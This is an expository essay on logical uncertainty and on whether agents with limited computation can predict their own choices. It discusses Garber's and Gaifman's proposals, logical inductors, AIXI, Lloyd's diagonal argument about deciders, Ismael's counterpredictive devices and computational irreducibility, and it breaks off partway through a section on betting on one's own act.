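# Logical uncertainty and what an agent can predict about its own behaviour with limited computation

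## What logical uncertainty is, and why an agent has it about itself

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. The usual example is a far-out digit of π, such as the one in position 10^100. The definition of π determines whether that digit is odd or even, but nobody has the computing resources to work it out, so a sensible person gives a probability of about one half that it is odd. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the main goal of research on logical uncertainty as making this sort of probability formal.

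A person also assigns a probability of one half to a tossed coin landing heads. If she has covered the coin with her hand, both outcomes fit everything she knows, so she can settle the question only by looking. This is called empirical uncertainty. With the digit, only one answer fits what she knows, and finding it takes no new observation, only more calculation than she can do. Many questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. To learn whether the number of books in a library is prime, for example, one has to count the books and then do some arithmetic.

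The figure of one half rests on two facts. Nobody knows a shortcut to the digit, and odd and even digits come up about equally often among those people have computed. The figure is not a theorem, however. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that mathematicians have yet to prove that π is normal (roughly, that every string of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) makes the use of such frequencies a general requirement on good reasoning. When a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a particular mathematical claim, the probability it assigns should match the rate at which similar claims are true.

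Such probabilities can also change without any new information from outside. In Yuan's example, a reasoner can see every digit of a large number N but does not know whether it is prime. Before she runs any tests, a reasonable probability that it is prime is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of N, or about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. If she then notices that the last digit is odd, the probability doubles to about 1 in 115, because this rules out half of the numbers of that size and none of the primes. If she also finds that 3 does not divide N, the probability rises to about 1 in 77.

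### Why the standard axioms leave no room for it

None of this is possible under the ordinary rules of probability. Yuan states these rules as three axioms for assigning probabilities to sentences, and calls an assignment that obeys them coherent. The axioms are that a trivially true sentence has probability 1, that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, and that the probability of A equals the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". Given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivially true sentence, so the first two rules give it probability 1, however long its proof. A reasoner who obeys the rules is therefore logically omniscient, meaning that she knows every logical consequence of her beliefs.

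Garrabrant and colleagues give a shorter argument. Suppose φ, the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, because the axioms of arithmetic already prove φ. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, so the reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner may still doubt sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, but the axioms determine every digit of π.

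The traditional defence of the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Someone whose probabilities break the axioms will accept a set of bets on which she is bound to lose. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing how demanding this standard is when the bets are about logic. The bookmaker can guarantee a win just by knowing one logical fact that his customer doesn't. If he had somehow computed the googolth digit of pi, he could take money from anyone who hadn't. It is hard to see why losing such a bet would make the customer irrational, since the bookmaker would win only because he had a better computer.

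Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, maintain that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience. That position is consistent, but it doesn't help someone who has only an hour of computing time to decide on a bet.

Setting the axioms aside and writing down 0.5 is not enough either, as a betting argument from the Alignment Forum shows. Suppose that the digit is odd. Then "the digit is even" contradicts arithmetic, and every sentence follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), including "I will win a billion dollars". A reasoner who gives "even" a probability of one half, and who accepts everything that "even" implies, should therefore value a bet on the digit at 500 million dollars or more. Nobody reasons like this, because someone who doesn't know the digit has not found the contradiction. So a theory of logical uncertainty has to permit the intermediate probability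 and also limit the consequences that a reasoner draws from a possibility that she doesn't know is impossible.

### Good, Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

The British statistician I. J. Good was among the first to see the problem, and he proposed a weaker form of coherence for reasoners with limited powers. He later used the term "dynamic probability" for a probability that changes because the reasoner has calculated further, without any new observation. In chess, one of his examples, the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play, yet a program's estimate of White's chances rises and falls as it looks more moves ahead.

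*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, reprinted from 1967) starts from the statistician Leonard Savage's complaint that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of personal probability, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Hacking therefore ties the axioms to what the person knows. She has to be certain of a logical truth only if she knows it is one, and a state of affairs counts as possible for her until she knows otherwise.

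In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, showed that the trouble spreads from mathematics into empirical science. His starting point was an objection by Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury which astronomers had known for more than half a century. Write T for the theory and e for the anomaly. By Bayes' theorem,

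P(T given e) = P(T) × P(e given T) / P(e).

Since everyone already knew e, both P(e) and P(e given T) equal 1, and conditioning on e does not change the probability of T. Old evidence could then never support a new theory, which is absurd. Garber argues that Einstein did learn something in 1915, which was that T entails e. A logically omniscient scientist cannot learn this, because she knows what a theory entails as soon as she thinks of it. Garber also found it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as a worse failing than ignorance of fact. He wrote that it should be no more irrational to be ignorant of the least prime above one million than of the number of volumes in the Library of Congress.

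Garber considered Good's kind of solution, under the name of evolving probability, and rejected it. On this approach, a person who learns that a hypothesis h entails e raises the probability of e given h to 1 and then restores coherence, which she can do in many ways. Suppose h had probability 0.4 and "h and e" had probability 0.3. The two must now be equal, and she can set both to 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, which would lower her confidence in h, leave it unchanged or raise it. The approach also fails in Einstein's case, where e was already certain. P(e given h) was therefore already 1, so discovering the entailment requires no change. Garber also objected to making coherence relative to what a person knows of logic. He thought this would leave too little mathematical structure and bring the disputed notion of knowledge into the foundations.

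His own proposal was more modest than either. A scientist with a particular problem works with a small language, containing only the sentences that matter to that problem. "T implies e" can be one of them, and the probability calculus can treat it as a single unanalysed block, much like "it is raining". Coherence then places no restriction on its probability. To make the block behave something like an implication, Garber added one condition:

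P(A and B and "A implies B") = P(A and "A implies B").

The condition is that B holds wherever A and "A implies B" both hold. He then proved that some probability function satisfies this condition and gives every such implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except when A is a tautology and B is a contradiction. The scientist can therefore learn a logical fact the way she learns any other, by conditioning on it.

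The philosopher David Corfield gives an example of this in a comment under Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and she is 50 per cent confident that it is right. A friend tells her that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula gives it. If the formula is right, it must pass this test. Suppose she had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong and still passing. Her new confidence is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

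The 0.1 in the example came from the reasoner's own judgement, and Garber's method gives no way to tell whether that judgement was good. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly object that proposals that suspend the axioms until someone finds a proof do not specify which probabilities to hold in the meantime. Haim Gaifman, whose work in the 1960s had precisely defined coherence for sentences, took up that question in 2004. He sketched a way for a reasoner with limited deductive means to assign probabilities to statements of pure arithmetic, requiring coherence only over a restricted set of sentences and inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues instead limit the bookmaker to efficiently computable betting strategies. Their logical inductor is a sequence of probability assignments to sentences that no such strategy can exploit.

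### Programs, proofs and ideal agents

Applying this to an agent's own behaviour requires a few definitions. A program is a finite list of instructions a machine can follow step by step. It is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same output. A computing budget is the number of steps a reasoner may take before it must answer. Logical uncertainty always depends on this budget, so one reasoner can be certain of a program's output while another, with the same information but less time, gives that output a probability of one half.

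A formal system consists of a precise language, some axioms written in it, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. Peano arithmetic, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, is the standard example. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier ones. A program can check proofs mechanically, so it can also search for them by going through all possible lists in order of length. A system is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because it proves every sentence in its language, a result called the principle of explosion.

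Formal systems of this strength can also describe programs. If a program stops and outputs 7, the system proves that the program outputs 7 and nothing else. One such proof is the record of the run, written as a list of sentences. This proof may be very long, and sometimes there is a much shorter one.

In decision theory, utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent may meet. An agent can maximise expected utility one action at a time, using everything it has learned so far, or it can evaluate whole policies. In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent evaluates policies from the standpoint it had before it learned its present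 information.

A problem due to Vladimir Nesov shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for 100 dollars. If it lands heads, he gives the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if he predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this sees nothing to gain by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying on tails had an expected value of 4,950 dollars (half of 10,000 minus half of 100), and a policy of refusing had an expected value of zero. UDT therefore says to pay.

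If the parity of the googolth digit of π replaces the coin, UDT requires the agent to reason from the standpoint it had before it worked out the digit. Ordinary probability theory has no such standpoint, because it assumes the reasoner always knew the digit. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists combining UDT with logical uncertainty among the field's open problems.

An agent also needs initial probabilities for how the world works. The Solomonoff prior is a probability distribution over computable hypotheses, each expressed as a program. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2 to the power of −n, so each additional bit halves the weight. The resulting predictor does as well as any computable one, up to a constant amount of error, but no program can compute it exactly.

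Marcus Hutter built an ideal agent, AIXI, on this basis. At every step, AIXI considers all programs that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took. It weights them by length and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. AIXI has much empirical uncertainty, because it does not know which program is producing its observations and rewards. It has no logical uncertainty, because it knows what each program would do in response to any action. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, and all the worlds it considers are computable, so none of them contains AIXI. It acts on its world from the outside, through fixed channels, and never has to think about itself. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a person playing a video game who can hold the whole game in his head.

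### The agent's own choice

Real agents are part of the world they act on. Demski and Garrabrant write that the action such an agent chooses is "just another fact about the environment".

Suppose an agent is a deterministic program that knows its own source code and its input. A program can know its own code without paradox, because a standard technique called quining lets it contain a complete description of itself. For this agent, "I will choose A" means "the program with this code, run on this input, outputs A", which is a statement about a computation, like a statement about a digit of π. The agent already has all the information that settles it, so if it is still unsure what it will choose, its uncertainty is logical. A logically omniscient agent would assign probability 1 to one action and 0 to every other before it began to deliberate.

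An agent's uncertainty about its own behaviour is purely logical only if the agent is deterministic and knows its source code and input. A person does not know her own source code, if she has one, and her doubts about what she will do tomorrow are partly doubts about her mood and what she will hear in the meantime. If a program consults a random device, the result is an empirical matter. An agent that does not yet know its input is empirically uncertain about which situation it will meet, but its policy, the full list of what it would do in each situation, is still a logical fact.

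If simulating a program step by step takes at least as long as running it, an agent cannot simulate its whole run and then use the result. For an agent that takes T steps in all, the simulation alone would take at least T steps, leaving none for anything further. But an agent can sometimes prove what a program will do without simulating it. Take a program that spends a million steps on some calculation and then outputs A whatever the result. Anyone who reads the last line can prove that it will output A without following the million steps, and the program itself could do the same. Whether an agent with limited computation can predict its own output therefore depends on whether a short proof exists and whether the agent finds it in time.

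The analogy with π fails in one respect. Estimating a digit of π has no effect on the digit, but an agent's estimate of its own choice may well affect that choice if the agent consults the estimate while deciding.

Three questions about such an agent are easy to confuse. One is whether anyone, including the agent, can predict its choice. The answer depends on how much computation the predictor can use, whether the agent sees the prediction, and how the agent reacts to it.

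Predicting its own choice can harm an agent even when the prediction is correct. An agent that compares its actions by expected utility has to work out what would happen if it took each one. The common method is to condition on the action, which means dividing the probability that the action and a given outcome both occur by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take an action, this means dividing zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant observe. The agent then has no expected utility for that action to compare with the others, and it may reject the better action for no good reason.

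The amount of computation needed to predict an agent can indicate how capable the agent is only if we also have some account of what the agent achieves. A thermostat takes little computation to predict, and a strong chess program takes far more. But a program that picks its moves with a good pseudo-random number generator is also very hard to predict, and it plays terrible chess. One way to put a number on the computation a predictor needs is Vanessa Kosoy's depth of analysis, the length of the longest contradiction that a reasoner can notice.

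## A decider whose decision is predicted in advance

Whether anyone can predict an agent's choice depends partly on how many agents the predictor has to handle. The most general predictor would be a single program that takes a description of any agent and situation and outputs what the agent will do. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) argues that no such program can exist, even if every agent is deterministic.

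Lloyd, a physicist, calls his agents deciders. A decider is a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can compute anything an ordinary program can. When given a question, it answers yes, answers no, or runs forever without answering. Lloyd assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the laws of physics, so a person choosing from a menu and a dog choosing between fighting and fleeing also count as deciders.

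### Reversing the diagonal

Every decider has a finite description, so we can number all the deciders 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can number the questions in the same way. The two lists form an infinite table that shows each decider's answer to each question. Here is the top left corner of an invented table, with one extra row at the bottom.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
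| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Decider 2 | no | **no** | silent |
| Decider 3 | yes | yes | **silent** |
| Reverser | no | yes | yes |

Suppose there is a perfect predictor, a program that takes the numbers of a decider and a question, always stops, and correctly reports "yes", "no" or "never answers". We could then use it to build another decider, the reverser. On question k, the reverser runs the predictor on decider k and question k, which gives a diagonal entry of the table (in bold). If the report is "yes", the reverser answers no. If the report is "no" or "never answers", it answers yes.

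In the example, the diagonal is yes, no, silent, so the reverser's row begins no, yes, yes. This row differs from decider 1's in the first column, decider 2's in the second, and decider 3's in the third. With only three deciders there is no contradiction, since the reverser could be the fourth. But the full list contains every decider, so the reverser is already on it, at some number n. On question n, the reverser runs the predictor on decider n and question n, which are the reverser itself and the question it is answering. If the predictor reports "yes", the reverser answers no, and if the predictor reports "no" or "never answers", the reverser answers yes, so the report is false in every case. The argument assumed only that the predictor is perfect, so no perfect predictor exists.

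Alan Turing used this kind of argument in the 1930s to show that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Lloyd concludes from his own version that some deciders can always be predicted and all deciders can sometimes be predicted, but no one can predict every decision. He adds that no general method can separate the predictable decisions from the others. The reverser follows fixed rules, so this unpredictability doesn't depend on chance.

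### Deciding before a deadline

The argument so far assumes unlimited time, but real decisions have deadlines. Lloyd therefore allows each decider T steps, where T depends on the combined length of the decider's description and the question. If the decider hasn't answered by then, that counts as a no, just as a dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight.

With a deadline of T steps, a perfect predictor does exist. It can run the decider for T steps and report "yes" if a yes appears and "no" otherwise. But Lloyd uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to show that any general predictor must sometimes take longer than T steps. Suppose one always finished within T steps. The reverser could run it and flip the result, which adds almost no time, so the reverser would meet the deadline too. It would then have a row in the table of deciders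 with a deadline, and in its own column it would again have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible.

A slower predictor avoids this problem. Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a program can compute the reversed diagonal in time proportional to T², so if the deadline is 1,000 steps, on the order of a million steps is enough. A reverser that tries to run such a predictor on itself does not finish before the deadline. Missing the deadline counts as a "no", and the predictor, which has more time, correctly reports "no". The reverser can therefore defeat only the predictors it has time to run. Without a deadline it has time to run any of them, which is why it could defeat every predictor in the first version of the argument.

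Lloyd also considers deciders that answer questions about deciders, including themselves. Each can take the description of any decider as a second input and simulate that decider instead of making its own decision. The same diagonal argument shows that a decider with a deadline cannot always work out its own decisions in time. Lloyd concludes that it is less efficient for a decider to simulate itself than to make the decision directly.

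### What the proof leaves open

Lloyd writes in some places that anyone who wants to know a decision must do at least as much work as the decider, and in another that this holds on average, but the diagonal argument supports neither claim. It shows only that any predictor meant to work for all deciders fails or is too slow on at least one entry in the table, and it doesn't show how the predictor does on the others. For example, a program whose last line always makes it output A is easy to predict, however long it runs.

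Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then choose the same dish as always, a half portion of chile rellenos with posole instead of rice. His wife already knew what he would order, without having to simulate his deliberation, because she had seen him order the same dish every time.

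The theorem is that for every predictor there is some decider that it gets wrong. Each individual decision still has a predictor that gets it right. For a single decider and a single question, the right answer is "yes", "no" or "never answers", and a program that prints the right one correctly predicts that decision, though nobody may know which program it is. If a decider always answers, its own program is a correct predictor for every question, though there may be no faster one.

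The theorem also concerns predictors that must be right every time. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the events to which she gives a probability of 90 per cent, about 90 per cent happen. Lloyd mentions work by Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler on approximate solutions to Turing's problem. Any given method must fail in some fraction of cases, but better methods can make the fraction smaller. A method that fails once in a thousand cases could attach a probability of 99.9 per cent to each of its reports and be well calibrated, although it could never justify certainty. (Whether a person who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to her own acts is a separate dispute among philosophers.)

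Lloyd offers a test with four questions to explain why people feel free. Am I a decider? Do I decide by reasoning that a computer could simulate? Can I simulate, at least in part, my own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can I predict my own decisions? He thinks that someone who answers yes to the first three and no to the fourth will probably believe she has free will, and that someone who answers yes to all four is lying. But the proof rules out only a decider that can predict all of its decisions. A decider can still truthfully predict some of them, as Lloyd could have predicted his lunch at Josie's if he had noticed his habit there.

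In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, the computer scientists Blum and Blum (2022) agree that a deterministic machine could rightly believe in its own freedom, but they reject Lloyd's explanation of the feeling. They accept that the machine doesn't consciously know its decision until it has made it, but they think the feeling comes from recognising that it has options and must compute further to choose among them. This seems to explain the lunches better. His wife's certainty didn't lessen Lloyd's sense of choosing, and he might well have kept that sense if she had told him what she expected.

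### A machine that hears the prediction

The reverser computes the prediction itself. A much simpler machine can prove the predictor wrong if it is given the prediction. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one. The box is entirely deterministic, and any programmer could write its code in a few lines.

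Ismael imagines the box facing a being that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814. This being knows the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle, and it calculates the whole future from them. In a deterministic world, it should be able to predict what the box will do. But if it has to announce its prediction to the box, the prediction will be false.

A box with two lights can respond to an announcement in four ways. It may flash green whatever it hears, flash red whatever it hears, do as the prediction says, or do the opposite. An announced prediction comes true only if it is a fixed point, meaning that the box responds to it by doing what it predicts. The first box has one fixed point (green), the second has one (red), and the obedient box has two. The contrary box has none, so no announcement to it can be correct. (If the prediction may be a probability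 and the box may act at random, a fixed point can exist, and reflective oracles use this to remove the contradiction.)

The contrary box is still easy to predict for a bystander who knows how it works and keeps her prediction to herself. If someone else tells it "green", she can predict at once that it will flash red. A predictor who has to tell the box his prediction may know just as much as she does, but he faces what Ismael explains as a regress. To calculate what the box will do, he must know what it will be told, and that is the result of the calculation he is trying to finish. As soon as he settles on a prediction, he has to revise it. More information, more time and a faster computer don't help him, because his prediction is one of the causes of what he wants to predict.

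In 1950 Karl Popper suggested that paradoxes like Gödel's can prevent a system from predicting its own future behaviour, and in 1960 Donald MacKay argued that a free choice has a kind of logical indeterminacy. Lloyd presents his theorem as a mathematically precise form of both suggestions. In 1965 Michael Scriven introduced the idea that contrary behaviour, in which an agent does the opposite of what was predicted, limits prediction even under determinism. David Lewis and I. J. Good were among those who replied.

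Ismael mentions a variant of Scriven's in which nobody tells the device the prediction. The device has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation, and does the opposite of the result. Speed matters in this version, because the predictor can predict correctly by finishing a calculation that the device is too slow to copy. Lloyd's reverser works in the same way.

A predictor can fail because of feedback from his prediction or because he lacks computation. To tell these apart, suppose that he writes down his prediction and seals it in an envelope before the agent acts. If he now succeeds where he failed before, the earlier failure came from feedback. Ismael's box is an example, since someone has to tell it the prediction. If the predictor cannot finish his calculation before the agent acts, he fails for lack of computation, and the envelope does not help. Nor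 does it help against the reverser if the reverser can work out what the prediction is. The predictor is safe only if his calculation takes more steps than the reverser can carry out.

A predictor can also avoid making a false prediction by never making one at all. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) considers a program that reacts to any prediction about itself by falsifying it. An agent that tries to predict this program can remain consistent only if its calculation never ends. The paper compares this case to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, with belief in place of provability, and the comparison holds up quite well. If the predictor's calculation never ends, the program keeps waiting for a result and never acts. An outsider who trusts the predictor never to report a falsehood can work out that the program will never act, but the predictor cannot report this without making it false.

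A prediction that influences its own outcome can also make the predictor more accurate. Ismael imagines asking an oracle, "Is the answer to this question that's about to be displayed 'no'?" The oracle cannot answer this correctly, but if the question is whether the answer will be "yes", either reply would be correct. Similarly, an agent whose forecasts of its own actions tend to bring those actions about may be very accurate, but this accuracy is not evidence that the actions were good.

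The effect of a prediction on the event it predicts matters more for some subjects than for others. Ismael notes that people can ignore this effect when they predict the tides in New Zealand or the winner of an Oscar, but not when they publish election forecasts, which affect who turns out to vote. It matters most when agents predict their own behaviour, because they can hardly avoid knowing the prediction.

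Ismael also argues that Laplace's intelligence could not exist as a part of the world, even if it never had to reveal its predictions. No matter how many past events it knows about, they fix the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and it cannot establish that by collecting facts from inside the world. This limit comes from missing information, so it would remain even with unlimited computation. Lloyd's theorem, by contrast, applies even to a predictor that has the decider's complete description.

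### Whether ordinary agents allow short cuts

The reverser and the contrary box exist only to defeat predictors. Most agents have other purposes, and a predictor might need much less computation to predict their behaviour than to simulate every step of it. Similarly, astronomers can calculate a gas planet's orbit from Kepler's laws without tracking any of its molecules.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram claimed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do after a million steps is to go through something very like those million steps. His examples were cellular automata, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. He suspected that human brains are irreducible too, and thought that this was the origin of the apparent freedom of the will. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can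 appear free without being free.

Wolfram gave no exact definition of computational irreducibility, but Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one for functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) must in effect compute f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1) along the way. Squaring is not irreducible, since you can find the square of 1,000 without finding the square of 999, but the function that gives the nth row of a complicated cellular automaton might be. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that the definition involves many choices of detail and that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it. No one has shown that ordinary agents are irreducible, although it is reasonable to guess that some are.

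Krumm and Müller think focusing on speed is a mistake in any case. They imagine an emotional cook, John Smith, who can make thousands of breakfasts. He might make an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup in memory of his late Canadian wife, or pho in memory of his travels in Vietnam. One evening, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, with perfect accuracy. They lock the scan in a safe with a powerful computer, which simulates the night and the following morning. John's world is deterministic and computable, so the simulated John makes the same breakfast as the real one.

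If the computer finishes before breakfast, the scientists can tell John that they knew about the omelette before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes afterwards, they can open the safe in front of him and show that nothing he felt that morning influenced what was inside. Either way, they seem to have reproduced his decision without his feelings. Krumm and Müller argue that the implications for John's freedom must be the same in both cases, so the computer's speed is irrelevant. The important question is whether the simulation had to contain counterparts of his thoughts and feelings. John has reason to worry if it could arrive at the omelette by some unrelated method. But if every successful simulation has to include a counterpart of his memory of his wife, then his thoughts produced the decision in the safe as well as the one in the kitchen.

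They call this property computational sourcehood, and in *Free Agency and Determinism* (Krumm and Müller, 2023), the published version of the work, they conjecture that many processes have it. Let T now stand for a Turing machine and x for its input. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so given a description of T together with x, it produces the output that T would produce. The conjecture is that for a large class of machines T, every universal machine's computation will, on most inputs, contain exact copies of the successive states of T, in some suitable form and in the right order. This has to hold even for a universal machine that takes far longer than T.

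Textbook universal machines behave like this. One that Krumm and Müller describe keeps a list of T's rules, looks up the rule for T's current state and symbol, updates its copy of T's tape, and repeats. At the end of each cycle, anyone who knows the code can read off T's exact state. It is harder to show that every universal machine does something similar, or even to state that claim precisely.

The claim does not hold for every T. Suppose T responds to an input of length n by finding the 2^n-th prime, then stops without output. A universal machine can have a special rule that recognises T's description and stops immediately. Krumm and Müller therefore exclude trivial or extremely wasteful machines, but they have not yet precisely described the class that remains.

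A second problem is defining what it means for U to contain the states of T. The natural definition, that some simple function can read the states of T off the states of U, is too broad because the function could do the computation itself. Suppose U is a clock that ignores its input and makes one mark on its tape at each step. A function that finds t marks on the tape can run T for t steps and report the result, so the clock would count as a simulation of every machine. Requiring the function to be fast doesn't solve this if its time limit is proportional to the length of the tape, because the limit grows with the number of marks.

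The simplicity requirement not only admits the clock but also excludes a real simulation. A universal machine U could simulate T step by step while encrypting all of T's working memory except the one or two cells in use. This is a simulation by any ordinary standard, but no simple function can read it. Krumm and Müller suggest requiring instead that the simulation preserve structure, so that states of T that are close together correspond to states of U that are close together. This excludes the clock, at least on the most obvious measure of closeness. They do not know which measure is right, and they leave the conjecture unproved.

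Even a proof of the conjecture would leave room for predictions that take little computation, because the conjecture is about machines that reproduce the exact output of every program. Lloyd's wife only had to predict one man's lunch, and her method would have been useless for other people. Krumm and Müller also allow in the preprint that which machines need step-by-step simulation may depend on the universal machine, so many predictors, but not all, might have to simulate a particular agent such as John step by step.

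### Recent claims of stronger limits

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) claims to prove that every autonomous agent is unpredictable from outside. An agent counts as autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its immediate input, these states help to generate its actions, and it can both read from and write to its environment. The proof makes such an agent imitate a universal Turing machine, with the environment as its tape. Predicting whether the agent will ever reach a certain state then amounts to solving the halting problem, which no program can do in general.

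This shows that some autonomous agents are unpredictable in Lloyd's sense, but not that all of them are, because the proof uses specially chosen rules for the agent. A thermostat might have a timer that prevents it from switching the heating on twice within five minutes. It meets all three conditions, because the timer is an internal state, the timer affects what the thermostat does, and the thermostat both measures and warms the room. But if the thermostat and the room have only finitely many states between them, a predictor can run the system until a state repeats and then predict everything that follows. Azadi's theorem on computing power depends on an extra condition, that the agent aims to achieve arbitrary goals. An agent that could achieve any goal could achieve the goal of imitating any computer. Few agents are like that, and the theorem that autonomy implies undecidability is stated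 without this condition.

A further theorem, meant to connect undecidability with irreducibility, assumes that the question about the agent's future can be undecidable for a single starting state. This is impossible, because the correct answer for one starting state is either yes or no, and a program that prints that answer decides the question. Undecidability arises only when one program has to answer for infinitely many starting states.

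The definition of irreducibility is also wrong. It requires the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of a process's output to be at least as great as the process's running time, give or take a constant. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. The process is itself such a program, so the complexity can't be much greater than the length of the process's code. If the code is 1,000 bits long and runs for a billion steps, the complexity is at most about 1,000 bits, far less than the definition requires. Only processes whose running time stays below a fixed limit on almost all inputs could satisfy the definition, and those processes don't need a short cut.

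Ganguly (December 2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a claim about self-knowledge, that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead it can predict. The setting is a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the error after a time t is at least C × ε × e^(λt), where λ measures how chaotic the system is and C is a constant. An agent that can tolerate an error of at most δ therefore has a prediction horizon of no more than

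(1/λ) × ln(δ / (Cε)).

With λ equal to 0.5 per day, C equal to 1, an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, the horizon is about 13.8 days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 4.6 days.

Ganguly argues that to find its exact horizon, the agent would have to check its predictions for every starting point and every length of time, and relates this to the halting problem. The paper's proof sketch omits the decisive step, which is to show how to turn any program into a chaotic environment where an agent that knew its horizon could tell whether the program stops. The paper's own formula makes such a construction look hard. In a known system, the formula gives a time by which the error must exceed the tolerance, so the agent needs to check only a limited period, whereas the halting problem is hard because nobody knows in advance when to stop looking.

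The claim may still hold for an agent that has to cope with every possible environment, including ones whose λ and C it cannot work out. It would then be another worst-case result like Lloyd's, and an agent could still know its horizon quite well in its own environment. Much of the horizon comes from imprecise measurement rather than logical uncertainty, so an agent with unlimited computing power would face that part too.

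Clech's *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), an unreviewed preprint (version of 23 September 2026), argues from a theory of free action that P does not equal NP. P equals NP if computers can quickly find the solution to every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and whether they can is a famous open question in computer science. In Clech's theory, a free act must be the event that first settles which of several open possibilities becomes real. He also assumes that a device which only computes a prediction, without influencing anything, cannot make an act less free, and that any fast algorithm could run on such a device. A fast and exact predictor would then settle the choice before the act did, so he concludes that no such predictor can exist. If completed acts also leave short records that a computer can quickly check, and each record fits only one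 choice, then identifying the choice is a problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find.

Clech states that his result is conditional and that he has not proved that human decisions satisfy its premises. The result therefore gives no independent evidence that people are hard to predict. It also doesn't help settle whether P equals NP, because proving the premises would itself prove that P and NP differ.

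## A person asked to bet on her own choice

While Lloyd was still studying the menu at Josie's, his wife could be almost certain that he would order the chile rellenos. Philosophers disagree about whether Lloyd himself, or anyone else who is still choosing, can rationally have a credence that they will take a particular option. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.

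Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of the negative answer. On the weaker version, a person who is choosing cannot be certain that she will or won't take an option. On the stronger version, she cannot have any credence about whether she will take it, not even 0.7. The main defenders of the stronger version are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Levi allows her to have credences about her later choices, and Spohn came to agree.

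Spohn's simplest argument is that a person doesn't need such a credence to choose. She needs to know what each option would lead to and how much she would like the result. She then takes the option she likes best, "be its probability as it may". White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* illustrates this with someone who is wondering whether to get out of bed and thinks she will probably stay there. If she took this as a reason to get up, and it persuaded her, staying in bed would no longer be probable and her reason would be gone. The forecast is no better as a reason to stay, because she can overturn it by getting up.

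### Putting a price on one's own act

Another argument starts from Ramsey's method of measuring a person's credence by the bets she would accept. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if it rains. If 70 cents is both the most she would pay for the ticket and the least she would sell it for, her credence in rain is 0.7. In general, the credence is that price divided by the prize.

Suppose she is choosing between option a, which is worth 10 to her, and option b, which is worth 9. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 3 if she does b. If she buys it at price p, her payoffs are those in the second row of this table instead of the first.

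| | She does a | She does b |
|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 10 | 9 |
| Ticket bought at price p | 10 − p | 12 − p |

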